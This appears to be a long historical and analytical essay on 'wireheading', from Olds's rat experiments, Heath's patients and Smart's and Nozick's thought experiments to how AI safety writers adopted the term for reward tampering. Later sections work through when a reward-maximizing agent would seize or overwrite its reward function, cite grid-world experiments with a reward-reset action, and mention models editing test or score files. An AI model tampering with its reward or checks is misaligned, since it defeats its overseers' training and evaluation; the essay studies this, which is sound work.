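Philosophers took up Olds's rats independently of the novelists. In 1962, more than six years before Niven's story about Owen Jennison, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that the rats reduced hedonism, the view that pleasure is the only thing good in itself, to absurdity, since a hedonist would apparently have to recommend a life spent pressing the lever. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart developed the idea further in Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism* (1973), in which he defends utilitarianism and Bernard Williams attacks it. Smart's half revises an earlier essay that another philosopher discussed in print in 1964, so the passage on the rats may be older than 1973.

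### Smart's electrode operator

Smart held that the right action is the one with the best consequences, but people who agree on that can still disagree about which consequences are best. Jeremy Bentham counted only pleasure, so he thought the game of pushpin was as good as poetry if it gave as much pleasure. John Stuart Mill thought some pleasures were higher than others, and that it was better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied. Smart argued that the two would rarely disagree in practice, because poetry leads to more pleasure later. It stays interesting, and it develops the imagination, which may help the reader make other people happy.

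To distinguish Bentham's view of pleasure from Mill's, Smart needed a simple pleasure that was intense, easy to repeat and free of bad effects, and he found one in the rat experiments. He writes that a rat would neglect food for the lever and in some cases press it every few seconds for hours. Like Olds, he infers pleasure from reinforcement, writing that the rat's learning to press the lever showed that the current gave pleasure. He then imagines a "voluptuary of the future," a bald man with several electrodes sticking out of his skull, one each for the pleasures of sex, eating and drinking. The passage doesn't mention any of Heath's patients.

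Smart admits that the human race might die out if everyone lived like this man. To answer the objection that the man would neglect everything else, Smart supposes that he does his full share of work in an office or factory and spends a few contented hours at the switch in the evening. This makes the electrode operator very unlike the popular image of the wirehead. Smart had to leave out the compulsion and self-neglect because otherwise even Bentham would have had an easy reason to condemn the life.

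Smart has no doubt that the electrode operator is contented and enjoying himself, but he argues that calling someone happy also expresses approval. On his account, a speaker calls a man happy only if the speaker is content for him to be in that state and would be content to be in it too. Most of us would be annoyed to hear that we were going to become electrode operators tomorrow, even if we knew that we would be perfectly satisfied by the evening. Smart compares this to a ride in a cable car. When he bought the ticket, he knew he would soon wish he hadn't, yet he would have been annoyed if the seller had refused him.

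What we want before using the electrodes can conflict with what we want while using them, and Smart doesn't think either preference settles the matter. A pure hedonist would have to welcome a society of electrode operators, while a follower of Mill would not. Smart's first reaction to such a society is "Surely not," but he treats the disagreement as an ultimate difference in attitude that argument can't resolve.

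The argument doesn't depend on what the rats felt, because Smart can suppose an electrode that gives pleasure. But the experiments give some reason to doubt his confidence that the operator would be contented. He defines contentment roughly as a relative absence of unsatisfied desires. In the experiments Shizgal describes, a few recent pulses were enough to make a thirsty rat choose more current over water. If a human electrode worked like that, the operator would have a new unsatisfied desire every few seconds.

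Smart borrows his account of enjoyment from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who suggested that to enjoy yourself is to be doing what you want to be doing and not to want to do anything else. The problem is that a person could meet that definition by pressing a button out of craving alone, with no pleasant feeling. Anyone who accepts it therefore cannot ask whether B-19 wanted the current without liking it.

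Smart supposes that his electrode operator might not be willing to trade his situation for any other. The closest real case is the woman with the thalamic electrode, who had her stimulator at home for years. She begged her family to limit her use of it, so she objected to her situation while she was in it and not only beforehand.

### Nozick's experience machine

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick described a machine that could give you any experience you wanted. According to *Principle of Utility*, a set of Simon Fraser University course notes, neuropsychologists stimulate your brain so that you think and feel you are writing a great novel, making a friend or reading an interesting book. Meanwhile, you float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. Nozick asks whether you should plug in.

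Smart's operator gets little besides pleasure. He knows he is sitting at a switch and doesn't think he is doing anything worthwhile. The person in Nozick's tank believes she has a rich and varied life, but the novel she thinks she wrote and the friend she thinks she made don't exist.

The two cases therefore count against different views. Someone who would refuse the switch but accept the tank can still believe that only experiences matter, as long as they think some experiences are better than others for reasons besides pleasure, which is roughly Mill's position. Someone who would refuse the tank thinks that something matters besides how life feels from the inside, such as actually having the friend, and so must reject both Bentham's view and the broader view that only experiences matter.

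People understandably confuse the cases, since both involve electrodes in the brain, serve as arguments against hedonism, and give the reader an offer to accept or refuse. Teachers also present them close together. The Simon Fraser notes go from Smart's distinction between happiness and contentment almost directly to Nozick's machine.

*Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone*, an essay from the discussion site LessWrong, describes what it calls a variation on Nozick's machine, a device that gives "maximal, beyond-orgasmic pleasure" for the rest of an abnormally long life. This is much closer to Smart's case than to Nozick's. The essay argues partly against people who think a superintelligent machine would be safe if its makers programmed it to maximize pleasure. The variation works well against them, but it leaves out the illusions of making friends and writing novels that made Nozick's original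 persuasive.

In the student paper *Wireheading*, Taylor (2012) writes that wireheading goes further than the experience machine because the happiness doesn't even come from a beautiful virtual world.

### Pearce's websites

The British philosopher David Pearce wants to abolish suffering in all sentient life, mainly by redesigning genes. He published his manifesto, *The Hedonistic Imperative*, in 1995 and started the site wireheading.com in 1999, according to his *Wirehead Hedonism versus Paradise Engineering* (2026). His sites came to include Delgado's chapter on pleasure, the extracts from Hooper and Teresi's book, Olds's account of his discovery, the case report on the woman with chronic pain, and video clips of rats stimulating themselves. Delgado and Heath had written about their patients before Niven's word "wirehead" existed, but readers who found their work through Pearce's sites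 encountered it under that name from science fiction.

BLTC's page on Heath and B-19 is one-sided. BLTC gives only the highest of B-19's three counts, and jokes that if people prefer brain stimulation to sex, stimulation can "cure" heterosexuality too. But Heath reported that B-19's interest in sex grew.

Many readers will also have met the sentence about B-19's "almost overwhelming euphoria and elation" on this page. BLTC attributes it to the 1972 paper but gets one word of the paper's title wrong. The sentence doesn't appear in Moan and Heath's abstract, which mentions euphoria but doesn't call it overwhelming. It may well come from the body of the paper, since it fits both the abstract and Heath's report of B-19's protests. But that can't be confirmed from the abstract, so the strongest words in the B-19 story should carry less weight than the abstract's milder ones. Heath's other 1972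 paper, "Pleasure and Brain Activity in Man," also uses milder language in the passages that Scientific American quotes.

Despite the name of his site, Pearce does not recommend wireheading. In the older version of his main essay, HedWeb's *Wirehead Hedonism versus paradise engineering*, he complains that any proposal to abolish suffering makes people think of either soma, the drug that keeps the citizens of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* docile, or the rat that frantically presses its lever until it dies. He thinks the rat is a disastrously bad guide to engineered happiness, because future people could be happy and still be clever, loving and curious. He calls electrodes and drugs "dirty and inelegant stopgaps."

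Pearce gives further reasons against wireheading in HedWeb's *Hypermotivation*. A population of wireheads would not last, because natural selection doesn't favor animals that neglect their young. People would also learn nothing from uniform bliss, just as they would learn nothing from uniform despair. He would rather have people move between degrees of well-being, so that a bad day is wonderful instead of sublime. They could still learn from things going better or worse.

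Pearce objected to the stereotype but repeated much of it. The older essay describes the rat's "enraptured frenzy" and its death from self-neglect, and gives rates of up to 10,000 presses an hour, well above the highest that Olds reported in 1958. It also asserts that stimulating the pleasure centers never becomes less enjoyable. The nearest scientific support is a finding in rats that the rewarding effect of the current is, in Shizgal's words, "not undermined by recent 'consumption.'" That finding concerns how hard a rat keeps working for the current, but Pearce turns it into a claim about how exhilarated the rat keeps feeling. Even the claim about work doesn't hold for every part of the brain, since Olds's rat with an electrode in the septal area eventually became sated.

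Pearce earlier called the rat "enraptured," but in the 2026 revision he says it shows wanting without liking and is "urgently miserable." The new description is better, but the rat's pressing proves neither pleasure nor misery.

### Do only unhappy people press compulsively?

Pearce claims that "only depressed or deeply malaise-ridden human subjects compulsively self-stimulate when wired," but cites no source for this in the essay. The claim closely matches Heath's remark to Hooper and Teresi that people don't stimulate themselves constantly as long as they feel good, and Pearce's site reproduces that interview. Taylor quotes Heath's remark and concludes that people who aren't depressed don't stimulate themselves compulsively, even when they have the chance.

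Some of the record supports this. B-19 was severely depressed, and the woman with the dial was in chronic pain. According to Taylor, she also had a history of addiction, so her behavior may have been due more to her own condition than to the electrodes.

Everyone in these cases was ill, and there were no contented people for comparison, so we can't tell whether healthy people would stimulate themselves less. Pearce's term "malaise-ridden" makes the claim that they would even harder to test, because it could describe almost anyone sick enough to need brain surgery.

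The man with narcolepsy is the most awkward case. Frustration explains his pressing better than depression does, whether or not the pressing counts as compulsive. Unhappiness also isn't enough to make someone crave unlimited current. The anxious German patient in Frank's book asked for less current than the amount that made him euphoric.

Heath's remark implies that the same patient would press less on a good day than on a bad one. Researchers could easily have checked this by recording a mood rating beside each day's count of presses. Until someone does, the claim is only a reasonable guess. It counts against the assumption that anyone with a button would press it until he collapsed, and the human evidence for that assumption is even weaker.

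Taylor's paper also shows how errors spread through these sites. Taylor repeats Hooper and Teresi's inflated hourly rate for B-19 and links to a copy of their text on paradise-engineering.com, which appears to be another of Pearce's sites.

### Wireheading as a treatment

Advocates of brain stimulation used Heath's results before Pearce did. Mancini (1986) quotes Heath's observation that patients brightened during septal stimulation, became more attentive and could calculate faster and usually more accurately. If he was right, the current did not leave them in a stupor. An anonymous essay from 2000 goes further and suggests that wireheads might be more active and productive than other people, which could give even someone who puts no value on happiness a reason to become one. Yampolskiy's *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (2014) quotes this essay alongside an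 opposing view from the LessWrong wiki, that a civilization of blissful wireheads tended by robots would have no art, love or scientific discovery.

Taylor sides with the optimists, pointing to people with hypomania, a mild form of mania, who are often cheerful, creative and highly motivated at the same time. The comparison shows that a high mood can go with a busy life, but not that an electrode would produce that kind of mood. Turchin and Denkenberger (2018), in *Wireheading as a Possible Contributor to Civilizational Decline*, write that new ways of stimulating the pleasure center could make life more interesting or could lead people to give up all outside activities. Emilsson, in *Wireheading Done Right*, separates fast, slow and spiritual euphoria based on a study of drugs. If electrodes also produce several kinds of pleasure, the effect on motivation might depend on the kind.

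Taylor also offers a practical answer to Smart's puzzle about preferences that change once the current is on. Anyone who wanted a stronger device would have to go without stimulation for a while before deciding, so the choice would be made with the current off. The woman with the dial would have been a difficult case, because each time she gave up the device she soon demanded it back.

On internet forums, the case for human wireheading has become more modest and humane. Contributors have proposed offering electrodes to dying patients whose pain can't be controlled with opioids, starting with those who need brain surgery anyway. For someone with weeks to live, the possible relief matters far more than the risk of addiction. Heath told Hooper and Teresi that septal stimulation had turned off pain in people with cancer and arthritis, which gives some hope for the idea, but these observations,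 like the rest of his work, lacked controls.

Other contributors replied that the current might leave the pain unchanged and add a desperate urge to press the button. Asking the patient might not help, since someone in that state could say whatever would get the button back. One suggestion was to rule out reconnecting the device and only then ask, but that could be cruel if the device had worked. Others would choose brain sites more closely linked to liking, or first try magnetic stimulation or ultrasound from outside the skull.

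The worry that patients might not answer honestly is serious, but doctors could address it with a blinded test in which they controlled the current themselves and asked only how much pain the patient felt. A patient who couldn't tell when the current was on would find it hard to shape his answers to get more of it.

### Did early AI safety writers read Pearce?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who became one of the first writers on AI safety, put *Algernon's Law*, a page about enhancing human intelligence, online in 1996 and updated it in February 1999. In it he calls David Pearce the inventor of "neurohacking" and quotes *The Hedonistic Imperative* at length, but the quotation is about an antidepressant drug. When he discusses electrodes, he calls wireheading "Niven's term" and recommends "Death by Ecstasy" and *Mindkiller*.

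In an October 1998 mailing-list message, *Re: Mind Control, 1965*, Yudkowsky sends readers to Olds, Niven, Robinson and Pearce, and says he copied the links from *Algernon's Law*. Wireheading.com did not exist yet. So Yudkowsky knew Pearce's manifesto early, but he credited the word to fiction and didn't need Pearce's collection of papers to learn the story.

He also repeats the claim that the rats pull the lever until they starve, ignoring the food beside them, but, unusually, he admires their single-mindedness. He wonders whether a weak current could give a person the same drive for intellectual work, as a background hum of "go go go." He thus treats the current as a source of motivation more than of bliss, which is close to how Berridge later interpreted it.

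The clearest evidence of wireheading.com's own influence is Yampolskiy's paper on AI systems that interfere with their own rewards. Pearce had told the story of the rat as a warning, but Yampolskiy cites his essay as a reference for the rats that cross an electrified grid to reach the lever, and for a picture of "a wireheaded man." Yampolskiy adds that self-stimulation displaced all the rats' interest in sex, sleep, food and water and led to an early death. However, even Olds's most persistent rat stopped to sleep.

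## How AI safety writing took over the word and the story

AI writers discussed machines that reward themselves before they called this wireheading. Yudkowsky was using Niven's word by the late 1990s, but for human brains. He applied it to machines in 2001 and credited it to fiction. Most later authors cited Olds's rat experiments instead, and some came to believe that the word itself originated in the laboratory.

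### A mailing list and a glossary

In January 1997 the philosopher Nick Bostrom sent *Superintelligences' motivation* (Bostrom, 1997) to the Extropians mailing list, whose members discussed how technology might transform human life. He asked what would happen if people tried to control a superintelligence through pleasure and pain, for example by promising it a reward for solving a hard physics problem. If it understood its own workings and could rewire itself, it could get the reward more quickly that way. Bostrom expected it to "simply turn on the pleasure directly" and lose all interest in physics. He proposed giving it a goal outside itself, such as actually solving the problem, because feeling pleased would not achieve that.

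The message doesn't mention wireheads, rats or patients. Bostrom does write about superintelligences "manipulating their pleasure centres." "Pleasure centres" was the popular name for Olds's discovery, but by then anyone might have used it without thinking of Olds.

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) joined the word to the idea. A draft of this book-length document circulated among transhumanists in April 2001, and the finished version came out in June. In the glossary, Yudkowsky credits "wireheading" to Niven's "Death by Ecstasy" and also mentions Robinson's *Mindkiller*. The word did come from fiction, but he may have picked the wrong story, because the earliest known use is in "The Defenseless Dead." He cites the collection *Flatlander*, which contains both stories, so he could easily have mixed them up.

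The glossary also gives the word several new meanings. A "wirehead AI" has replaced its real goal with whatever indicates that it has reached the goal. The "wirehead problem" is any failure of this kind, including one in which part of a program assigns itself an undeserved high value. The "wirehead fallacy", the only one of these terms that has to do with pleasure, is the belief that any sufficiently intelligent being must value pleasure above everything else.

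Yudkowsky's real-life example was Eurisko, a program that the AI researcher Douglas Lenat had designed to discover useful new rules. Lenat reported in 1983 that one rule had earned nearly the highest rating by adding its own name to the list of discoverers of other valuable findings. In 1998 Yudkowsky had referred readers of a mailing list to both Olds and Niven, but his 2001 glossary entry cites two works of fiction and a program, and no animal experiments.

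### The rats replace the novels

Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that even AI systems with harmless goals could behave harmfully unless their designers took care. Yampolskiy's 2014 paper on AI systems that interfere with their own rewards draws on this work for the Eurisko story and for a much broader idea of wireheading, which mostly covers cases without a wire in the brain. Citing Omohundro, Yampolskiy lists counterfeiting money, cheating in school, paying for favorable product reviews and having sex with contraception. In each case, people get a reward without doing what it was supposed to encourage. He also calls drug use, from caffeine to heroin, a classic example of human wireheading.

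Yampolskiy traces the word "wireheading" to Olds and Milner's experiments. He cites Heath's 1963 paper as a report of successful wireheading experiments on humans. But Heath warned in that paper that patients might press a button often for reasons other than pleasure. Yampolskiy leaves out the warning and writes that people believe direct stimulation is the most pleasurable experience possible.

Yampolskiy also claims that stimulation, unlike drugs or sex, does not produce tolerance, and that our appetite for it appears insatiable. He gives no source for this. Pearce had made a similar claim in his essay on wirehead hedonism, and Yampolskiy cites him for other details about the rats, so he may have got the idea there.

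The claim that brain stimulation causes neither tolerance nor satiation needs separate evidence for each part. Tolerance means that the same current has less effect after weeks of use, while satiation means having had enough for now. Olds's reports partly support the claim about tolerance, since he described rats that kept up their rates of self-stimulation for months. But his septal rat did become sated, so the claim about satiation is false for at least some electrodes.

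We can't learn much about people from either result. The woman with the thalamic electrode often tampered with her stimulator to get more current. Perhaps the usual amount no longer satisfied her, which would suggest tolerance, or perhaps she had wanted more from the start. Turchin and Denkenberger nevertheless repeat the claim about tolerance in their essay on civilizational decline, again without a source. They say electricity avoids the problem because it stimulates neurons directly. This is a weak explanation, because drugs that produce tolerance also act on neurons.

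In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2013) calls the 1954 article on the rats "the original wireheading paper," though the earliest known use of "wirehead" came almost twenty years later. He compares the rat's lever to the "delusion box," an imaginary device that Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau described in 2011. The box lets an AI agent change what it observes, including its reward. Hibbard considers the analogy precise for agents that learn from rewards, because both the rat and the agent can raise their reward with a single action. However, the agent supplies the program that the delusion box runs, whereas the rat could only use the wire that Olds had put in its brain.

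Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, opens his chapter on self-delusion with the same experiments and a drawing of a rat at its lever. He describes the research more carefully than most AI writers do. He notes that rats with wires in some parts of the brain avoided the lever, and he says that rats preferred stimulation to food, to the point of starvation, in "subsequent experiments." But he doesn't name those experiments, so readers can't easily learn that the rats could eat only during a short session each day.

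### Mistakes about the 1954 paper

By 2021 the rats had become a standard example in technical work. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) lists four ways an agent could interfere with the function that computes its reward. It labels two of the examples hypothetical and one, a bug in a Super Mario game, "partially real." The only one it labels simply "real" is about brains and, citing Olds and Milner's 1954 paper, describes their rats as quickly becoming addicted to pressing the button and even forgetting to eat and sleep.

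The evidence usually given for these claims came later, from the 1965 experiments on hungry rats and Olds's 1958 account of the 26-hour run, which ended in sleep. The closest result from Olds and Milner's first tests is the hungry rat that passed up food on the T-shaped runway. Even if they mentioned that rat in the 1954 paper, one animal's behavior in a short test would not show that rats in general forgot to eat, and it would not be evidence about sleep.

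Everitt and colleagues add that doctors saw similar effects in people with electrodes implanted to treat mental illness. That description fits many of Heath's patients, but Everitt and colleagues cite the case report on the woman with the dial, who had chronic pain, and the Mind Hacks post that quotes it. The post's other patient, who became fond of his switch, had Parkinson's disease.

Turchin and Denkenberger make a more obvious mistake. They write that rats will press a lever for cocaine until they starve or even die, and cite Olds and Milner's 1954 paper, but the rats in that paper pressed for electric current, as its title makes clear. Rats did give themselves cocaine in other experiments, which Hibbard describes immediately after the rats that starved for current. Someone working from a passage like his could easily attach the wrong citation. The mistake matters because cocaine is poisonous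 in large doses, so a rat that dies while taking it may have died from the drug, and its death doesn't show that a rat would starve itself for current.

The other common mistake is to trace the word to the rat experiments. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2026, first posted in November 2025), Africa and Ting write that the term "originates from" experiments in which rats stimulated their pleasure centers instead of seeking rewards such as food. They too cite the 1954 paper. Yet their reference list includes *Creating Friendly AI*, whose glossary credits the word to Niven.

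Yampolskiy had already made a similar claim, as had Turchin and Denkenberger. Yampolskiy's version is the easiest to defend, because he writes only that the term "traces its origins" to the rats. Niven explained wireheading by describing such experiments, so the word does go back to them through his fiction. Turchin and Denkenberger leave out that step and write that the term appeared as a short description of the experiments themselves.

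Pearce's site may have encouraged the mistake. An archived copy of his essay, *Wirehead Hedonism*, has "A rodent wirehead" just below the title. A reader who saw "wirehead" applied to a rat could reasonably take it for a laboratory term, and might then take the wirehead's near-certain death, which Niven added, for an experimental result.

### How often rats, patients and fiction appear

The table shows what eight texts use to discuss wireheading. The texts include several of the most-cited works on the subject, but they are not a random sample of AI writing.

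| Text | Rats | Human patients | Fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 1997 | No | No | No |
| Yudkowsky, 2001 | No | No | Niven and Robinson |
| Hibbard, 2013 | Yes | No | No |
| Yampolskiy, 2014 | Yes | Heath's 1963 paper | A short story about a superintelligence |
| Hibbard, 2015 | Yes | No | No |
| Turchin and Denkenberger, 2018 | Yes | The woman with the dial; Heath's patients at second hand | The Strugatskys, an opera and a *Star Trek* episode |
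| Everitt and colleagues, 2021 | Yes | The woman with the dial and a blog post | No |
| Africa and Ting, 2026 | Yes | No | No |

Six of the eight texts mention the rat experiments, and all six cite the 1954 paper. Five of them also claim that the rats neglected food or died, but none of the five cites the 1965 experiments for this. Three texts mention human patients and three mention fiction, but only Yudkowsky traces the word "wireheading" to fiction.

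Heath's septal patients are almost absent from the eight discussions. Yampolskiy cites the 1963 paper without describing any of its patients. Turchin and Denkenberger mention depressed people who stimulated themselves only when they felt depressed. They take this from Taylor, who was quoting Heath, but they don't name Heath. They also write that only a few "accidental" cases of human wireheading are known, although Heath gave his patients buttons on purpose. B-19, the most famous patient in popular science, doesn't appear in any of the discussions.

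AI safety writers probably cite the rats and leave out the human patients because they want an example of a creature that pursues a reward and neglects what the reward is for. A rat pressing a lever is such an example, regardless of what it feels. The patients are more useful for deciding whether stimulation feels good, which most of these writers didn't need to do. But leaving the patients out also removes some of the evidence against the popular image, such as Heath's remark that people did not stimulate themselves constantly when they felt well.

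### From a feeling to a number

In Bostrom's 1997 message, the machine wants to experience pleasure, and the pleasure it gives itself could be "maximally intense" and last indefinitely. Four years later, Yudkowsky discusses a machine with a "pleasure counter", which is only a number recording how many goals the machine has achieved. He says people who commit the wirehead fallacy expect such a machine to take over whole solar systems just to store larger numbers. He argues that a mind can learn from success and failure without feeling pleasure or pain.

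Yampolskiy also explicitly distinguishes a machine's reward from human pleasure. He writes that he knows of no way to make a computer feel pleasure or pain as people do, although it is tempting to compare a machine that triggers its own reward to a person seeking pleasure. A designer could punish the machine by subtracting points, but there would be no reason to think this hurt. Everitt and colleagues treat the reward as a real number that a computer program calculates from information about the world.

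Writers kept the older language longest when describing the rats. Everitt and colleagues put "reward" in quotation marks when they write about the rats' brains, but they still say the electrode was in the "pleasure center." Africa and Ting also refer to pleasure centers, in a paper where the machine's reward is a score between zero and one. Some writers used the older language for machines too. *The Wirehead Problem*, an undated web essay, discusses superintelligences that stimulate "their pleasure centres."

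A few writers acknowledged the difference between wanting and liking. Tomasik, an essayist who writes about reducing suffering, defined wireheading in 2014 as faking reward signals. He noted that electrical stimulation can produce pleasant sensations, cravings for more stimulation, or both. The Next Web (2021) said that the rats may have felt craving without enjoyment. It also said it was a rumor that they regularly pressed until they starved. Rats did not regularly starve this way, though some in later experiments did give up nearly all their food.

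Writers first described machines as if they were addicts, and Turchin and Denkenberger later applied the vocabulary of AI to people. They describe pleasure as a "reward function" created by evolution and warn of a human "reward-hacking epidemic". They apply this language to alcohol, gambling, social media and crime.

### How "reward tampering" entered technical work

The titles of Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter's papers show the change of term. In 2016 they published *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*. The title of a 2017 paper with other colleagues used "corrupted reward channel," and that of their longer paper, first posted in 2019 and revised in 2021, used "reward tampering." The longer paper mentions "wireheading" as other people's term for the problem, citing Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and a book by Yampolskiy.

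Everitt and colleagues don't explain why they changed the name, but their distinctions suggest a reason. They separate reward tampering from the broader category of reward hacking, a term they trace to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues. That paper also uses the word "wireheading," but doesn't discuss the neuroscience.

Everitt and colleagues then divide reward tampering into two problems. In one, the agent interferes with the reward function itself, for example by changing its code or the way people update it. An agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer might replace one with its own version that always gives the maximum reward. This tampering would look very little like a rat pressing a lever. In the other problem, the agent leaves the function alone and feeds it misleading information.

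Researchers don't use "wireheading" consistently to make this distinction. Everitt and colleagues use it for interference with the reward function's code or output, and classify the delusion box as a problem of misleading information. Hibbard treats the delusion box as the closest equivalent of wireheading, and Yampolskiy calls it "indirect wireheading." Africa and Ting, who kept the older word, define it as a kind of reward hacking in which the agent tampers with "the observation channel." That is much closer to what Everitt and colleagues call misleading information than to what they call wireheading. An engineer told only that a system was at risk of wireheading would therefore not know whether to protect the reward function or the information going into it.

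## Which distortions affect reasoning about reward tampering

Reward tampering would be a concern even if Olds had never implanted electrodes in rats. The basic argument applies to any agent that chooses its actions to collect as much reward as it can. If such an agent can get more reward by interfering with the process that produces it than by doing its task, it will interfere.

### The argument without a brain

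Everitt and colleagues make the argument precise by separating two kinds of reward. The intended reward is the number the designers would want the agent to get for the situation it has produced. The observed reward is the number it actually gets from whichever version of the reward function is running at the time. They define a standard reinforcement learning agent as one that maximizes the expected sum of its observed rewards. The agent can raise that sum by improving the situation or by changing the function, and its objective gives equal weight to reward gained either way.

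Suppose an agent has 100 steps and gets a reward of 0.6 for each step of honest work, for a total of 60. It could instead spend five steps gaining control of its reward, getting nothing in the meantime, and then give itself the maximum of 1 for each of the remaining 95 steps, for a total of 95. An agent that maximizes the total will therefore tamper, and it would do so as long as gaining control took fewer than 40 steps, the point at which the two plans tie.

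If tampering might fail, whether it is worth trying depends on what happens after a failure. If the operators would shut the agent down and leave it with nothing, tampering is worth trying only when the chance of success is above 63 percent. If the agent could go back to work, it would lose three points by failing and gain 35 by succeeding, so it would try at any chance above about 8 percent. An agent that earned 0.97 for each honest step would finish with 97 points and have no reason to tamper.

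Africa and Ting prove a stronger conclusion from stronger assumptions. In their model, rewards lie between 0 and 1, the agent can always tamper to get the full 1, and honest actions give at most some lower number on average. Constant tampering gives a reward of 1 at every step, which no plan can beat. If honest actions give at most 0.6 on average, an agent loses at least 0.4 on average with each honest step and can never make it up. The proof leaves out the effort of gaining control and the chance of failure, so it describes an agent that already controls its reward, as Olds's rats did with their lever.

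Neither argument mentions pleasure or craving. But both start from an agent that maximizes reward, and neither shows that training produces one.

### A feeling or a number

In the popular image, a wirehead presses the button for the feeling, so someone who starts from that image may picture a tampering AI as pursuing a feeling too. It is doubtful that even the patients were doing this, since B-19 clearly wanted the current but may not have enjoyed it much. The agent in the example doesn't need to feel anything to choose 95 over 60.

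In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater" because he thinks its pleasurable associations in ordinary English are misleading. In his example, a person trains an AI to put trash in a can by pressing a button whenever it succeeds. Calling this a reward button makes it sound like something the AI must want. But pressing it adjusts the AI's internal settings so that the AI becomes more likely to do the same kind of thing again, and it is much less obvious why an AI would want that.

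The comparison with a pleasure center also misplaces the reward. A rat's pleasure center is part of its brain, but an AI's reward is usually part of the equipment used to train it. In the discussion under Turner's *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* (2025), one commenter points out that a model already in use will presumably have no reward signal to overwrite. Another replies that the first AI systems to match human abilities may keep learning while people use them, in which case the signal would still be there.

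Thinking of reward as a feeling can lead to two opposite mistakes. Someone who doubts that machines feel anything might conclude that they can't wirehead, though the example shows that they can. Someone else might assume that every system trained with rewards must crave them, because rewards are pleasant by definition.

There is some evidence that people make the second mistake. In a review posted below Turner's 2022 essay, a reader admits making the errors the essay describes and says its passages on the word "reward" helped. The review documents the word's influence on at least one person, but it doesn't mention rats, electrodes or wireheads, so the influence of the popular image is only plausible.

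### A reward with a limit

Yampolskiy wrote that our appetite for brain stimulation appears insatiable, although Olds's septal rat was sated after about 1,000 presses. An AI's designer can set a limit on its reward. Capping the reward for each step doesn't remove the incentive to tamper, because the agent in the example could never get more than 1 per step and still did better by tampering. A cap on the total looks safer, since an agent that has reached it gains nothing from tampering further.

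Metoyer tested such a reward in November 2026 (*Satisfied, Not Solving*). The agents had 640 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a small grid world. Besides the reward for reaching the goal, they had three artificial "needs": to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need began at 0.5 and grew a little with every step. An agent got a reward whenever the sum of the squared needs fell, and lost the same amount whenever it rose.

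This design limits the agent's total reward over an episode to 0.75. The squares of the three needs add up to 0.75 at the start, and because the rises and falls in between cancel out, the total reward is that starting sum minus the final sum. The agent therefore can't gain by letting its needs grow and then relieving them.

Metoyer then gave some agents an action that reset all three needs to zero. Agents learned the task in 2 of 80 training runs with this tampering action available, and in 71 of 80 without it. In a second grid world, they learned the task in 0 of 20 runs with the action and 20 of 20 without it.

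The 78 agents did not press their buttons obsessively, so they do not fit the image of a wirehead too absorbed to look for the door. An agent choosing among its seven actions at random would press on 14 percent of steps. In the four versions of the first task, the typical agent pressed on 6, 10, 19 and 27 percent, so two of the four were below chance. Their overall behavior stayed close to random. Metoyer concludes that the training algorithm failed to teach them the task, which is a safer description than saying they learned to tamper.

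An agent that maximized its reward would have solved the task. Metoyer checked 200 layouts of each grid world and found that an agent could press the reset once or twice, still reach the goal, and collect a total reward of at least 1.46. The agents that failed in the first task collected about 0.7.

Metoyer suggests an explanation but did not test it. An agent that presses at random keeps its needs near zero, so it collects nearly all of the satisfaction reward without learning anything. The frequent small rewards for pressing may then mask the rare reward for reaching the goal. If this is right, the problem was that the satisfaction reward was too easy to earn.

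Charging for each press solved the problem, as these results for one version of the first task show:

| Cost of each press | Runs that learned the task | Typical share of steps spent pressing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0% |
| No tampering action | 20 of 20 | Not applicable |

Metoyer had predicted that only about 3 of 20 runs would succeed at a penalty of 0.1 per press. The sharp change may be partly due to how the penalties add up. With no penalty, a typical agent in this version pressed about 39 times an episode. That many presses would subtract 0.39 at 0.01 each, well below the 0.75 available, but 3.9 at 0.1 each.

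Some of Metoyer's other agents behaved much more like Olds's rats. They had no reset action, their needs grew quickly, and picking up the key relieved one need. In recorded episodes, they tried to pick something up between 137 and 184 times on average and never reached the goal. This activity lost them reward because the other two needs stayed near their maximum.

Metoyer used small grid worlds and, apart from a few settings, one configuration of one training algorithm, so the results are weak evidence about larger systems. They do show that a capped reward isn't automatically safe. Metoyer writes that people often assume it is, but their usual reason is that a cap weakens the incentive for extreme behavior, not that rats are insatiable. The popular image has a documented influence on what AI writers such as Yampolskiy say about appetite, but its influence on reward design is only plausible.

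### Planning to press and learning to press

Olds's rats and the Tulane patients began stimulating themselves only after someone else had implanted electrodes in their brains. In the popular image, the stimulation feels so good that anyone who understood it would ask for the implant.

An AI agent could work out in advance that tampering would bring more reward, and plan to do it. It could also tamper by chance, get a high reward, and become more likely to do it again.

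The second way depends on how training changes the agent. In one simple method, which Africa and Ting used, the trainer keeps a running average of past rewards as a baseline. After each action, the change in the agent's tendency to repeat it is:

change = learning rate × (reward − baseline)

Suppose an agent has always worked honestly and received a reward of 0.6 at each step, so its baseline is also 0.6. Another honest step changes nothing, because the reward equals the baseline. Now the agent presses the reward button by accident and gets 1. This is 0.4 above the baseline, so training makes pressing more likely. The baseline also rises. If it moves a tenth of the way toward each new reward, it is now 0.64. The next honest step still gets 0.6, which is 0.04 below the baseline, so training makes honest work less likely.

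If the agent never presses the button, the button's reward of 1 never enters the training calculation. Training would be exactly the same if the button gave a thousand times as much reward as honest work, because the size of a reward can't by itself strengthen an action the agent has never tried. This protection isn't perfect in a neural network, where the same parameters affect many actions. A model that gets high rewards for editing test files might become more likely to edit the file that holds its score, even if it has never done so.

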